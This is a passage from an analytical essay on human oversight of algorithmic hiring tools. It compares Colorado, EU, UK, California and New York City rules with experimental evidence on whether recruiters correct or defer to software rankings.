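Colorado tried to regulate the system by statute. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) required developers and deployers of high-risk AI to use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Business Law Today's *Colorado Enacts Law Regulating High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* explains that a deployer could show reasonable care by running a risk management programme, completing an annual impact assessment and giving people the required notices. The assessment had to cover the tool's purpose and data, the risk of discrimination and the deployer's plans for monitoring.

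This was still much less than Green asks for. An employer had to describe its human oversight but did not have to show by experiment that it worked, and nobody had to approve the tool.

Governor Jared Polis signed the Act in May 2024 "with reservations". DLA Piper (2024) quotes his complaints that it regulated results "regardless of intent" and created a "complex compliance regime". The first complaint applies equally to disparate-impact law, which had regulated results regardless of intent for decades. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) had urged a veto, arguing that legislators had rushed the bill through without analysing where existing law fell short. StateScoop reported that technology companies said the bill would stifle innovation and raise their costs.

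The legislature postponed the Act to June 2026. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to overturn it on free speech and equal protection grounds, and the Justice Department moved to join the case. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April. Polis signed the replacement on 14 May.

Both business and advocacy groups supported the change. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Law to Target Transparency Under Gov. Polis Rewrite* (2026) reports that, according to Polis, a working group of industry and consumer advocates unanimously backed a new framework in March. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026) lists the American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado, a disability rights coalition and the state's technology association among the witnesses who supported the bill. A communications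 workers' union, Consumer Reports and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce wanted amendments. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored the bill, called the 2024 law "pretty aggressive" in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

A sponsor of Colorado's 2024 AI Act blamed "massive amounts of money" for its end, according to the Kiowa County Press' *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* (2026). The privacy group EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) criticises the loss of the duty of care, the risk programmes, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general. Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology told the Miami Herald that the new law "puts it more on the individual". Civil rights groups may have accepted the new law because the old one, which had twice been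 in doubt and was now in court, might never have protected anyone.

### Duties on the system and duties on single decisions

Under the law that the Colorado General Assembly passed in 2026, an employer must give notice that it uses the software and explain the software's role within 30 days of an adverse decision. The person affected can then ask to correct wrong data and to have a human reconsider, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The two Colorado laws would treat the hypothetical cases quite differently:

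| | 2024 Act: assess the system | 2026 Act: review on request |
|---|---|---|
| When the main check happens | Every year, whether or not anyone complains | After a person loses out and asks |
| Case A | Comparing all 500 applicants could expose the gap between men and women | Review could help one woman but would not reveal the gap |
| Case B | Testing could show that unrecorded work lowers scores, if someone thought of it | The worker can explain about the lorries |

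Assessing the system is better at finding a fault that affects many people slightly, and review on request is better when the affected person knows a fact that the software lacks. Green objects that review on request makes people act after the harm, when many don't know their rights or can't afford to use them. Requiring people to ask also reduces the time spent on reviews. Reviewing all 497 rejected applicants in Case A at three minutes each would take about 25 hours, but if 5% of them asked, it would take 75 minutes. An interviewee in Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Joins States Favoring AI Disclosure Over Audit Mandates* suggests that reviewing every rejected applicant might count as commercially unreasonable for a large employer.

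The 2026 law doesn't require employers to correct "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". The worker in Case B could ask the warehouse to correct the record of 40 hours spent picking. It is less clear whether the warehouse must then recalculate the rate of 80, because the rate might count as a score.

The law also applies only if the software materially influences the decision. Law and the Workplace (2026), an employment-law blog, advises employers to consider changes that would keep their tools below that threshold. An employer could do so honestly by no longer relying on the output, or it could just tell recruiters that the decision is theirs, which is the loophole Green describes. The law makes the second approach harder by listing ranking and scoring among the ways software can influence a decision, so the company in Case A would have trouble denying that its software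 influenced the decision.

### The cost of testing software that keeps changing

Employers can fairly object that testing in advance is expensive. If a proper trial costs $50,000, it adds $100 per applicant for a company that screens 500 people and $1 for one that screens 50,000. The 2024 Act partly exempted deployers with fewer than 50 employees for this reason. Vendors could spread the cost by running one trial for all their customers, but Green warns that people's responses to a tool depend on local details. A trial with recruiters who have all day provides little evidence of how recruiters with an hour would respond to the same tool.

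The results also go out of date. A vendor may change its model a month after the trial, and recruiters may check the rankings less as they get used to the software. Supporters of prior testing reply that monitoring has to continue after adoption, but repeating a full experiment after every update would be impractical. Employers could more easily keep a fixed set of old applications and rank them again after each update. If the top 40 barely changes, the old trial is still informative about the software, but if 15 names change, the employer has good reason to run a new trial. Employers would still have to sample recent decisions to see whether recruiters had become careless.

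### Someone to appeal to

Defenders of personal answerability object that tests and committees leave a rejected person with nobody to question. They argue that a certificate showing the software is accurate on average does not address the complaint of someone it has assessed wrongly.

Although Green doesn't propose removing people from most decisions, his argument casts doubt on appeals. If people are bad at overriding software, a second reviewer may do no better than the first. This doubt is convincing when the second reviewer sees only what the first one saw, but much weaker when the appeal brings new information. The worker in Case B can tell an appeal panel about the lorries, and the panel doesn't need to understand the algorithm to see why the score is wrong. An applicant in Case A, who doesn't know why the software ranked her low, has much less to add.

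### Bias in decisions made without software

People also discriminate without software. In an experiment by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2004), employers in Boston and Chicago called back applicants with white-sounding names about 50% more often than applicants with similar résumés and Black-sounding names. A rule that blocks software until someone proves its worth could therefore preserve human decisions that are worse than the software's.

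The reply is that software can also make fair reviewers unfair. Wilson and Caliskan (2025) report in *AI’s threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* that people screening candidates without AI chose mostly white candidates 49.3% of the time. When a biased system favoured white candidates for high-status jobs, the figure was 90.4%. Different recruiters' prejudices may also partly cancel out, unlike the bias of a shared tool.

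Green's trials would in principle settle the matter for a particular tool, since they compare people using it with people working alone. His default is harder to defend, because he would usually keep the human process when evidence is missing or unclear, although nobody has had to prove that process fair either. That caution makes sense for a court deciding whether to jail someone. But in hiring, where the existing process may be a tired recruiter skimming résumés, an employer with a poor record could reasonably try a promising tool on a few vacancies while it collects evidence.

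## Whether people who see a ranking exercise judgement of their own

An employer that tries out a tool in this way will want to know whether its recruiters correct the ranking or copy it, and much of the argument about responsibility depends on the answer. Workday's defence assumes that its customers' recruiters really decide, as does the wish for a named person who could have decided otherwise. Green, however, thinks people oversee software badly. The evidence so far suggests that people follow recommendations closely when candidates are hard to tell apart, and that they are often wrong when they go against the software.

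### Choosing between equally qualified candidates

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) fully describes the experiment behind Wilson and Caliskan's figures on biased advice. The 528 participants lived in the United States and signed up through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The analysis covers 1,526 hiring scenarios in 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper.

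In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two of the candidates were white, and another two were either both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. Names and memberships of student and ethnic associations signalled their race. A separate group had rated work histories for each job, and the researchers gave these four candidates the ones with the most similar ratings. The fifth candidate was unqualified, and the researchers threw out any scenario in which a participant chose that person. In the remaining scenarios, participants left out one of the four similarly rated candidates, so someone choosing among them at random would pick mostly white candidates half the time.

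Everyone chose first without AI, and then with recommendations that were even-handed, moderately biased or severely biased. The moderate bias matched how strongly three real language models had favoured white candidates, or reversed it. Under severe bias, the simulated AI recommended both candidates of one race and neither of the other. These are the estimates for high-status jobs:

| Recommendations | How often they favoured white candidates | How often participants chose mostly white candidates |
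|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% |
| Even-handed | 50% | 48.8% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75.0% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90.4% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25.0% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9.3% |

Participants reproduced the moderate bias almost exactly and resisted the severe bias only about one time in ten. The pattern was much the same for low-status jobs.

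Participants could be swayed by the AI even when they called its recommendations unimportant. These participants changed their choices by only 4% on average when severe bias followed the usual stereotypes, but by 49.3% when it went against them. They may have recognised familiar kinds of bias and missed unfamiliar ones. If so, training recruiters to watch for familiar stereotypes won't help much against a CV parser that misreads career breaks.

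Before choosing, some participants took an implicit association test, a timed sorting task that measures how readily someone links a group with an idea, in this case race with status. Many employers use such tests in bias training. Taking the test first seemed to raise the selection of candidates who defied the stereotype, by up to 13%. But none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, and people's scores on the test didn't predict their choices, so these results are a weak basis for requiring every recruiter to take one.

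Most participants were not recruiters, although the researchers found no sign that hiring experience made a difference. The AI also gave simple recommendations, not a ranking. A more important limit is that the candidates were equally good. Someone with no reason to prefer one of them loses nothing by taking the software's suggestion, so the experiment doesn't show how many people would follow it when another candidate was clearly better. The findings still matter for rankings, because applicants on either side of a cut-off are often nearly tied, and a biased tool could do a lot of harm by settling those ties alone.

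### Recruiters who can search beyond the list

Professional recruiters in Denmark set aside their software's recommendations more often. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies that recruiters at Jobindex, the country's largest job portal, handled between April 2023 and July 2025. These recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023 the software has first shown them a list of 100 recommended candidates, which they can work through or skip to search with keywords and filters instead. They skipped the list for 21,695 vacancies, or 37%.

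Kaya and Bogers divided the rate at which women in the database were chosen by the rate for men, as the four-fifths rule does:

| Who chose | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|
| Software alone | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who used the list | 0.85 |
| – people they contacted from the list | 0.79 |
| – people they found by searching afterwards | 0.88 |

The figure for software alone is hypothetical. It is calculated as if Jobindex had contacted the candidates at the top of each list, and as many of them as the recruiter actually contacted.

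Recruiters who used the list didn't just copy it. The ratio was 0.65 among the listed people whose entries they saw and 0.79 among those they contacted. It rose even though the search results hid names, photos and gender. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the recruiters may have wanted a varied shortlist, consciously or not.

The recruiters decided when to use the list, partly based on how difficult a vacancy looked and its industry. The difference between 0.81 and 0.85 may therefore come from the vacancies and not from the list. Comparing the software and the recruiters on the same vacancies is safer. Where recruiters used the list, its top names had a ratio of 0.71 and the people contacted had a ratio of 0.85. Even this comparison measures balance between men and women, not good judgement, because Jobindex doesn't know who got the jobs. The ratio also counts everyone in the database, qualified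 or not. Kaya works for Jobindex.

Jobindex gives its recruiters more room to disagree than the recruiter in Case A has. On average they saw 106 CVs per vacancy and contacted 23 people, and they could leave the list whenever they liked. Their freedom still depended on their workload, because Jobindex tells recruiters to spend less time on each vacancy in busy periods. Kaya and Bogers think this may explain why the ratios rose and fell from month to month.

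### Feeling in control

Recruiters' own accounts are a poor guide to how much they decide themselves. One of the 22 American recruiters who spoke to Surati and colleagues said, "I'm the deciding factor, right?" Most of the others also felt in control, often because they saw the AI's work as low-level help.

The director who had Gemini draft rubrics described an AI-written one that the team had not read closely. Its seventh item didn't belong, and the team had never asked candidates about it, but it affected how they ranked people. Someone could carefully weigh every answer against that rubric and still apply a criterion that nobody at the company chose.

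Many recruiters also had little say over whether to use AI. One said her company had set a goal for the coming year of using it to be more productive. Others worried about losing skills. A recruiter who asked ChatGPT to write screening questions about unfamiliar technologies said she was "just reading from a prompter". If she can't assess engineers without the software, she has little basis for rejecting its assessment of them.

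Some recruiters did resist. One didn't trust AI at all for screening. Several had become suspicious of résumés that matched a job too perfectly, because they assumed the applicant had used AI. They relied instead on gut feeling about who would fit in. Gut feeling is independent of the software, but it may be no fairer. One recruiter admitted that "my bias is so imbued in all of our hiring".

The interviewers relied on what people remembered and chose to say. They didn't watch anyone work or compare decisions made with and without the tools.

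### Good advice and less effort

Recruiters might also pay less attention as the software improves, and so make more mistakes. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 experiment, Dell'Acqua attributes this to the effort that checking takes. Suppose a recruiter thinks checking is worthwhile only if the chance of an error is above 10%, and that checking always reveals the right answer. If the tool is right 85% of the time, the recruiter checks everything and makes no mistakes, but if it is right 95% of the time, the recruiter checks nothing and makes five mistakes in every 100 decisions.

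To test the idea, Dell’Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters at their usual hourly rates, with a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each judged 44 applications for a software engineering job on mathematical ability alone. The applications came from an OECD survey that had tested people's maths, so there was a right answer for each one. Some recruiters worked without AI. The others got a tool that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or almost always, and they knew which. The first 12 applications were practice. These are the approximate results for the other 32:

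| Accuracy of the tool | How often recruiters followed it | Recruiters' own accuracy | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | – | 72% | 20 |
| 75% | 53% | 75% | 30 |
| 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 |
| Almost 100% | 85% | 85% | 19 |

Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters did worse with the 85% tool than with the 75% tool, but the evidence is thinner than the paper's title suggests. Recruiters scored 74% with the first and 75% with the second, a difference that could easily be chance. A clearer gap appears only on a 10-point scale that also counts how confident recruiters were, and even that gap is on the edge of statistical significance. Recruiters with the 85% tool also spent about as long on each application as those with no tool. The difference therefore seems better explained by the weaker tool making recruiters look harder than by the better tool making them inattentive.

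The more troubling result is that recruiters with the 85% tool did worse than the tool would have done alone. They went against it in about 26 of every 100 decisions. To end up with an accuracy of about 74%, they must have corrected roughly 8 of its mistakes and spoiled roughly 18 of its correct answers:

Correct decisions = 85 + 8 − 18 = 75

Recruiters disagreed with the 75% tool far more often, in about 47 of every 100 decisions, and were about as accurate as it was, so their disagreements must have helped about as often as they hurt. More experienced recruiters did better than others with the weakest tool and worse with the near-perfect one, apparently because they were more willing to trust their own judgement in both cases.

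These results also undermine the simple model, in which checking always produces the right answer, because recruiters working alone were right only 72% of the time. But the task may have put them at a disadvantage, since it measured only maths and gave them limited information about each person. Real recruiters also judge things that the software doesn't measure.

### Managers who overruled a hiring test

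Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, found a similar problem in real hiring. They studied 15 companies that had introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call centre work. The test, an online questionnaire about skills, personality and how people would handle situations at work, rated each applicant green, yellow or red. The companies encouraged managers to use the ratings but let them hire whomever they liked.

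The test contained useful information. After companies introduced it, new employees stayed about 25% longer. This mattered to the companies because half of the employees who left did so within 99 days, and every new employee spent weeks in paid training.

Hoffman and colleagues then asked what happened when managers overruled the test. They counted an exception each time a manager hired someone while passing over an applicant with a better colour, and divided the total by the largest number of exceptions possible. Suppose 10 green and 5 yellow applicants compete for 4 jobs, and the manager hires 3 greens and 1 yellow. The yellow applicant got in ahead of 7 greens, which makes 7 exceptions. Hiring 4 yellows ahead of all 10 greens would have made 40:

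Exception rate = 7 ÷ 40 = 17.5%

The average exception rate was 22%. Among 445 managers, those with higher rates hired people who left sooner, even when choosing from similar applicants. If managers had overruled the test mainly because they knew something the test didn't measure, the people they chose should have stayed longer. The exceptions didn't seem to bring in faster workers either, as hourly output was no higher among the people for whom the researchers had that data, about a quarter of those hired.

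A manager's exceptions could reflect prejudice or honest mistakes, and the researchers couldn't tell which from the data. They also couldn't see job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would wrongly appear to have overruled the test. They tried to allow for this, but nobody had randomly assigned managers to follow the test or ignore it.

Even so, the study is a strong reason not to treat frequent overriding as proof of good review. A company that required recruiters to reject, say, 20% of the software's recommendations might get worse hires. The result is an average, though, so some of the overrides in the study may have been excellent decisions.

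### The applicants below the cut-off

Even if the recruiter in Case A ignored the scores and never misjudged an application, no person would judge the 460 applicants (92%) below the cut-off. Better training or a stricter duty to think independently would not help these applicants.

Reading further down the list helps, but the recruiter is still following the software's order. If the parser put good applicants with career breaks at the very bottom, the recruiter won't reach them by reading numbers 41 to 80. A random sample of the 460 unread applications gives each one the same chance of being read. Reading 40 more applications at three minutes each would take two hours and reduce the share left unread only from 92% to 84%.

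Suppose 23 of the 460 deserve an interview. A random sample of 40 would contain two of them on average, and at least one about 88% of the time. The other 21 would still miss out, so sampling does little for individual applicants. It mainly helps the company estimate how many good people the ranking misses.

One sample gives only a rough estimate. If the recruiter finds two good applicants among the 40 sampled, the best estimate is 23 among the 460, but the real number could plausibly be from 3 to 78. If the recruiter finds none, there could still be around 30. Sampling ten similar vacancies would narrow the range. Finding 20 good applicants among the 400 sampled would put the likely number between 14 and 35 per vacancy. A company that saw those figures and still read only the top 40 applications would be choosing to miss good applicants.

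Sampling also changes the gap between men and women. The ranking put 30 of 300 men and 10 of 200 women in the top 40. A random sample of the rest would contain, on average, between 16 and 17 women:

| Applications opened | Men read | Women read | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 40 only | 10% | 5% | 0.50 |
| Top 40 and a random 40 | 18% | 13% | 0.74 |
| Top 40 and a random 60 | 22% | 17% | 0.80 |

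Reading 60 extra applications raises the ratio to four-fifths while avoiding the danger the Office of Legal Counsel saw in numerical targets, that someone would choose an applicant because of their sex. But the table only counts whose applications are read, and the gap in interviews would stay wide if the recruiter treated the extra applications as a formality. To prevent this, the company could mix them in with the top 40 and hide the scores.

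### What an override rate counts

Employers and vendors can use the same decisions to produce very different override rates. The recruiter in Case A turned down 28 of the top 40 applicants. A vendor could count those as disagreements and report that people override its software 70% of the time. Measured against all 500 applicants, the rate is 5.6%. The recruiter never advanced anyone whom the software had ranked too low to be read, so a rate that counted only those overrides would be zero.

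Recruiters at Jobindex didn't look at the list for 37% of vacancies, so this figure doesn't measure how often they disagreed with it.

Even a well-defined rate can't show whether the overrides were any good. Suppose two recruiters each review 100 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 15 are wrong, and each overrides 10:

| | Mistakes corrected | Right answers spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
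| Careful recruiter | 8 | 2 | 9 |
| Careless recruiter | 2 | 8 | 21 |

The careful recruiter and the careless one both override 10% of the software's recommendations. The careful recruiter corrects more than half of the software's mistakes, while the careless one does hardly better than someone choosing 10 recommendations to override at random. To tell them apart, the employer has to find out how often each recruiter overrides the software when it is wrong and how often when it is right.

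### Telling agreement from deference

A recruiter who nearly always agrees with the software may be copying it, or may have read the same applications and reached the same conclusions. Dell’Acqua's figures show how much agreement can arise without any influence. Recruiters working alone were right 72% of the time. If they had never seen the 85% tool, and their mistakes had nothing to do with its mistakes, they would have agreed with it whenever both were right or both were wrong:

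0.85 × 0.72 + 0.15 × 0.28 = 0.654

They actually agreed with it 74% of the time, so most of what looks like obedience could have happened anyway. The same calculation for the 75% tool gives 61%, but recruiters who saw that tool agreed with it only 53% of the time. Some of them may have gone against it because they knew it was unreliable.

An employer can measure the software's influence by hiding its output from some recruiters at random. Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) did this in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* with 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs, all of whom had completed an interview with an AI system. They randomly assigned each applicant to a recruiter who saw the résumé and a keyword score, or to one who also saw the AI's report on the interview. A hiring manager who didn't know about the experiment then interviewed everyone the recruiters had shortlisted.

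The report clearly influenced recruiters. Those who saw it chose people with weaker keyword scores but better ratings from the AI. Of the candidates they shortlisted, 46% passed the final interview, compared with 29% for recruiters who hadn't seen it, though the real advantage could be anywhere from about 1 to 34 percentage points. Each report linked to a video and transcript of the interview, but recruiters mostly didn't open them.

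These recruiters relied on software they hadn't checked, and doing so probably improved their decisions. That may trouble people who want a reviewer to take responsibility, because a recruiter can defer to a good tool, get good results and still be unable to explain why one candidate was better than another. Aka and colleagues studied only junior technical jobs and did not measure how people performed once hired. Two of the researchers are affiliated with micro1, which makes the interview system.

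Hiding the output shows whether it affects recruiters' choices, but not whether they would catch its mistakes. To test this, the employer can plant mistakes that a reader could spot. The company in Case A could take 200 old applications that plainly describe the required experience. One recruiter would see each application with its correct score, and another would see it with the low score it would get if the parser had left the experience blank. Recruiters who read the applications would choose these people about equally often under either score. If they chose 50% of those with the correct score and 20% of those with the false one, the score would have outweighed the contents of the application. With 200 applications, the 30-point gap would be accurate to within about 9 points. No current applicant would lose a job because of the test, since the applications are old.

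Such a test can also help show who should fix the problem. Zhao and Wei recommend comparing people who work alone, people who see only a prediction, and people who see a prediction linked to its evidence. In Case A, the linked evidence would show that the parser had found no work experience, which a recruiter could check against the résumé in seconds. If linking the evidence closes most of the gap, recruiters lacked information that the vendor could have supplied. If the gap stays wide, the more likely causes are too little time or fear of having to justify an override, and the employer controls both.

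## How much human involvement the law requires

Laws on automated decisions define how much a person must contribute before a decision counts as human, and the threshold varies from law to law. If a decision counts as automated, the employer may have to warn applicants, explain rejections and have a person review the decision. Many of those duties don't apply when the decision counts as human, although discrimination law applies in both cases. The laws rarely require employers to test whether their recruiters would catch the software's mistakes, although employers can do so.

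### "Solely" automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities finalised in 2018 treat denying someone a job opportunity as a significant enough effect. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example of such a decision.

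An employer can still automate such a decision if it is necessary for entering into a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Employers can seldom rely on consent, because someone who wants the job is hardly free to refuse. An employer that relies on contractual necessity or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

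Under the authorities' guidelines, a recruiter who clicks "reject" beside every low score does not take the decision outside Article 22, although a literal reading of the word "solely" would suggest otherwise. The guidelines require a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. Dutch judges were similarly demanding in the 2023 Uber and Ola rulings, which concerned ride-hailing drivers.

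### When a score is itself the decision

The Court of Justice went further in *SCHUFA* (case C-634/21) in December 2023. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a low score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in outline, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the lender had made the decision.

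The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time. The judges were worried about a gap in legal protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, which knew how the score worked, and the lender would not have the information to give one.

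Hiring has the same gap. In Case A, the vendor knows how the ranking works and the recruiter doesn't. Nobody ranked below 40 got an interview, so the company relied very heavily on the ranking. *SCHUFA* concerned credit, so applying it to jobs requires an inference. The inference is fair because the Court's reasoning depends on how heavily the user relies on the score, not on anything specific to loans.

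The vendor's role determines who owes the Article 22 duties. SCHUFA was a controller because it compiled scores for its own business. A vendor that ranks applicants only on an employer's instructions is a processor, so the employer would owe the duties for both the ranking and the rejection. A vendor that builds its own profiles of candidates and sells scores to many employers looks more like SCHUFA and could owe the duties itself.

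The ruling doesn't define how much reliance counts as strong. A court can't settle that just by counting how often people agree with a score, because they would often have reached the same answer without it.

### Meaningful human involvement in the United Kingdom

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law, and the new provisions took effect in February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. An algorithmic ranking of applicants is profiling, so an employer that relies heavily on one will find it harder to show that its recruiters were meaningfully involved.

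The Act also changes what follows when no person is meaningfully involved in a decision. In the EU, an employer needs one of the three grounds before it can leave a decision to software. A British employer generally needs one only if it uses sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. For other decisions, it must tell people that it has decided about them in this way, and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A London employer that wrongly believes its recruiters are meaningfully involved has therefore failed to provide these safeguards, while a Paris employer that makes the same mistake may have made thousands of decisions it had no right to automate.

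The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, says in its AI guidance that reviewers should have the authority and competence to go against a recommendation, and should weigh it with other factors instead of applying it routinely. It warns that automation bias or a system nobody can interpret may make a review meaningless. The guidance predates the Act, and the regulator has since consulted on guidance for the new test. Ministers can also specify by regulation what counts as meaningful human involvement, so the standard could change without a new Act.

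### California's three-part test

California regulates hiring software under two sets of rules. The Civil Rights Council's discrimination rules already cover software that only helps a person decide. The privacy rules, whose provisions on automated decisions apply from 1 January 2027, cover much less.

Under section 7001(e) of the privacy rules, software counts as automated decision-making technology only if it replaces or substantially replaces human decisions, meaning that a business uses its output to decide without human involvement. According to Zweifel-Keegan (2026) in *A view from DC*, for human involvement to count, the reviewer must understand what the output means and how to use it, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the power to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

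The California Privacy Protection Agency's first draft of the rules, from November 2024, also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" human decisions, such as a score that a reviewer uses as a primary factor. The agency narrowed the definition in May 2025 and adopted the rules that July, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*. It also dropped a passage that would have had businesses evaluate the need for human involvement when they assess the risks of their software.

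A business covered by the rules must notify people before using the technology, explain on request how it processed their information, and offer either a way to opt out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. The business doesn't have to offer an opt-out or appeal for software that only assesses ability to do the job in a hiring decision, if the software works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. The company in Case A might rely on this exception, but the gap between men and women would make that risky.

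The rules apply only to businesses that have annual revenue above roughly $28 million, handle the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing such information. Zweifel-Keegan points out that Colorado's law has no such threshold and also applies to nonprofits.

### Material influence in Colorado

The law Colorado passed in 2026 applies to software used to "materially influence" a decision. The software's output must be a "non-de minimis factor" in the decision, meaning more than a trivial one, and it must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. The law still applies if a person makes the final choice. It doesn't cover incidental, trivial or clerical uses, or tools used solely to summarise or organise information for human review.

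Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), issued in August, sought public comment on two standards for how much an output must influence a decision before the law covers it. The broader standard would cover an output unless its effect was "trifling, trivial, or incidental", even if other factors mattered more. The narrower one would cover an output only if it was a substantial factor, and an employer could argue that it was not by pointing to independent information that had played a significantly larger role.

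Businesses wanted the higher threshold. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, pointed to California's rules, which cover software only if it replaces or substantially replaces human decisions. EPIC and two other advocacy groups asked for stronger rules. By October the state had chosen the narrower standard, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026).

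The rules in the state's August notice also presumed that a score or ranking of an individual influenced a decision if the decision-maker reviewed it, or used it to screen what they would see, and the result was consistent with it. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters, reports that the attorney general adopted the final rules on 19 November. The final rules presume influence when an employer reviews a score or ranking before or during the decision.

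An employer can rebut the presumption. Under the narrower standard in the August notice, relevant evidence would show that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial other information, reached a result consistent with it, understood the subject and had the authority to decide. These conditions closely resemble California's, but a California company that believes its recruiters meet the test can treat its software as outside the rules and tell applicants nothing. In Colorado, the law applies to a company whose recruiter saw the score unless the company has evidence to rebut the presumption.

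Crenshaw objects that a presumption based on agreement confuses correlation with causation, because a good reviewer and a good tool will often reach the same answer. The objection has some force. A recruiter who looked at the recommendations of Dell'Acqua's 85% tool and ignored them would still agree with the tool in about 65 of every 100 decisions, and the October presumption would cover all 65. But the employer is much better placed than the applicant to show what happened. The August notice gave the example of a decision-maker who records a judgement before seeing the software's output, which would take little effort and be easy to prove.

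### What a Colorado reviewer must do

Someone who loses out after software materially influenced a decision can ask for "meaningful human review", to the extent commercially reasonable. The statute defines this as review by a person whom the employer designates and who has authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer must also:

- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available
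- have training in how to conduct the review
- have enough information to understand the output's intended use, limitations, types of input and principal factors
- not "default to the system output".

Crenshaw describes the statute as requiring only a trained individual with authority to override the output. This omits two of the more demanding conditions, that the reviewer consider the primary evidence and not default to the output. A reviewer for Case A who saw the ranking but not the applications would fail both.

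It is harder to tell whether a reviewer who has read the evidence is deferring to the software. Upholding the original decision doesn't prove deference, because the software may have been right. The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (August 2026) treated a full reversal as a sign that the review had been meaningful. That inference calls for caution, because managers who overruled a hiring test in Hoffman and colleagues' study were often wrong.

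Other parts of the August draft were more useful. Where feasible, the reviewer could not be the person who made the original decision or that person's subordinate. Upper management could not steer the review, and the employer had to shield the reviewer from retaliation. The statute required that the reviewer have authority and information, and the draft added this protection. It also barred software from assisting in the review and required reasons that addressed the affected person's own evidence. Like California's test, it set no minimum time for a review.

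The draft distinguished cases by what might have gone wrong. If the software had malfunctioned, the employer could correct it and run the decision again. If it had lacked important information, the reviewer would probably have to consider new evidence from the person affected. In one of the draft's examples, a shop refuses a customer a credit card, and the reviewer only has to confirm that the software worked and that the customer's credit score was below the threshold.

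This distinction could decide the outcome in Case A. Suppose the parser left a woman's experience blank because of her unusual career break. A reviewer who only checks whether the ranking program worked as designed will find that it did, because its designers meant it to treat a blank as no experience. She needs the reviewer to read her résumé, but she has to know about the blank to ask for that. Colorado gives her a way to find out. The August draft let people obtain the inputs about them as well as their final rank or score, and Crenshaw complains that the October version still did. Access to the inputs would make an appeal much more useful to applicants, who otherwise have little idea what the software got wrong.

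Timing is a harder problem to fix. The employer has 30 days after rejecting her to send the notice, and under the August draft it would have another 45 days after her request to finish the review. If she takes a week to reply, the answer could arrive almost 12 weeks after the rejection, when all three jobs are probably gone. The draft required employers to suspend an adverse outcome during the review "where possible", but a company that has already hired three people may well say that suspension isn't possible. An employer can reinstate a dismissed worker more easily than it can give an applicant a job that someone else now holds.

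The employer would have to prove that a review was not commercially reasonable. The August draft's factors included the harm, whether it was reversible, the employer's size, and the cost of one more review. A three-minute reading costs so little that the company in Case A could hardly refuse a single request on that ground. Investigating the software would cost much more.

### New York City's Local Law 144

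New York City's law shows what can happen when an employer decides for itself whether a test applies. The city council passed Local Law 144 in 2021. It covers software that issues a score, classification or recommendation and is used to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" in hiring or promotion. "Substantially assist" sounds broad, but the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection defined the phrase narrowly in its 2023 rules. The law applies only if the employer does one of the following:

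- relies on the output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other single criterion
- uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's judgement.

An employer that gives a score 40% of the weight and two other criteria 30% each is therefore covered. If it gives the score 33% and an interview 34%, it isn't, although the score could still decide who gets the job. Colorado would treat such a case differently. In one example from its August draft, an employer that weighs a software score equally with the interviewers' scores has to explain the software's role to a rejected candidate.

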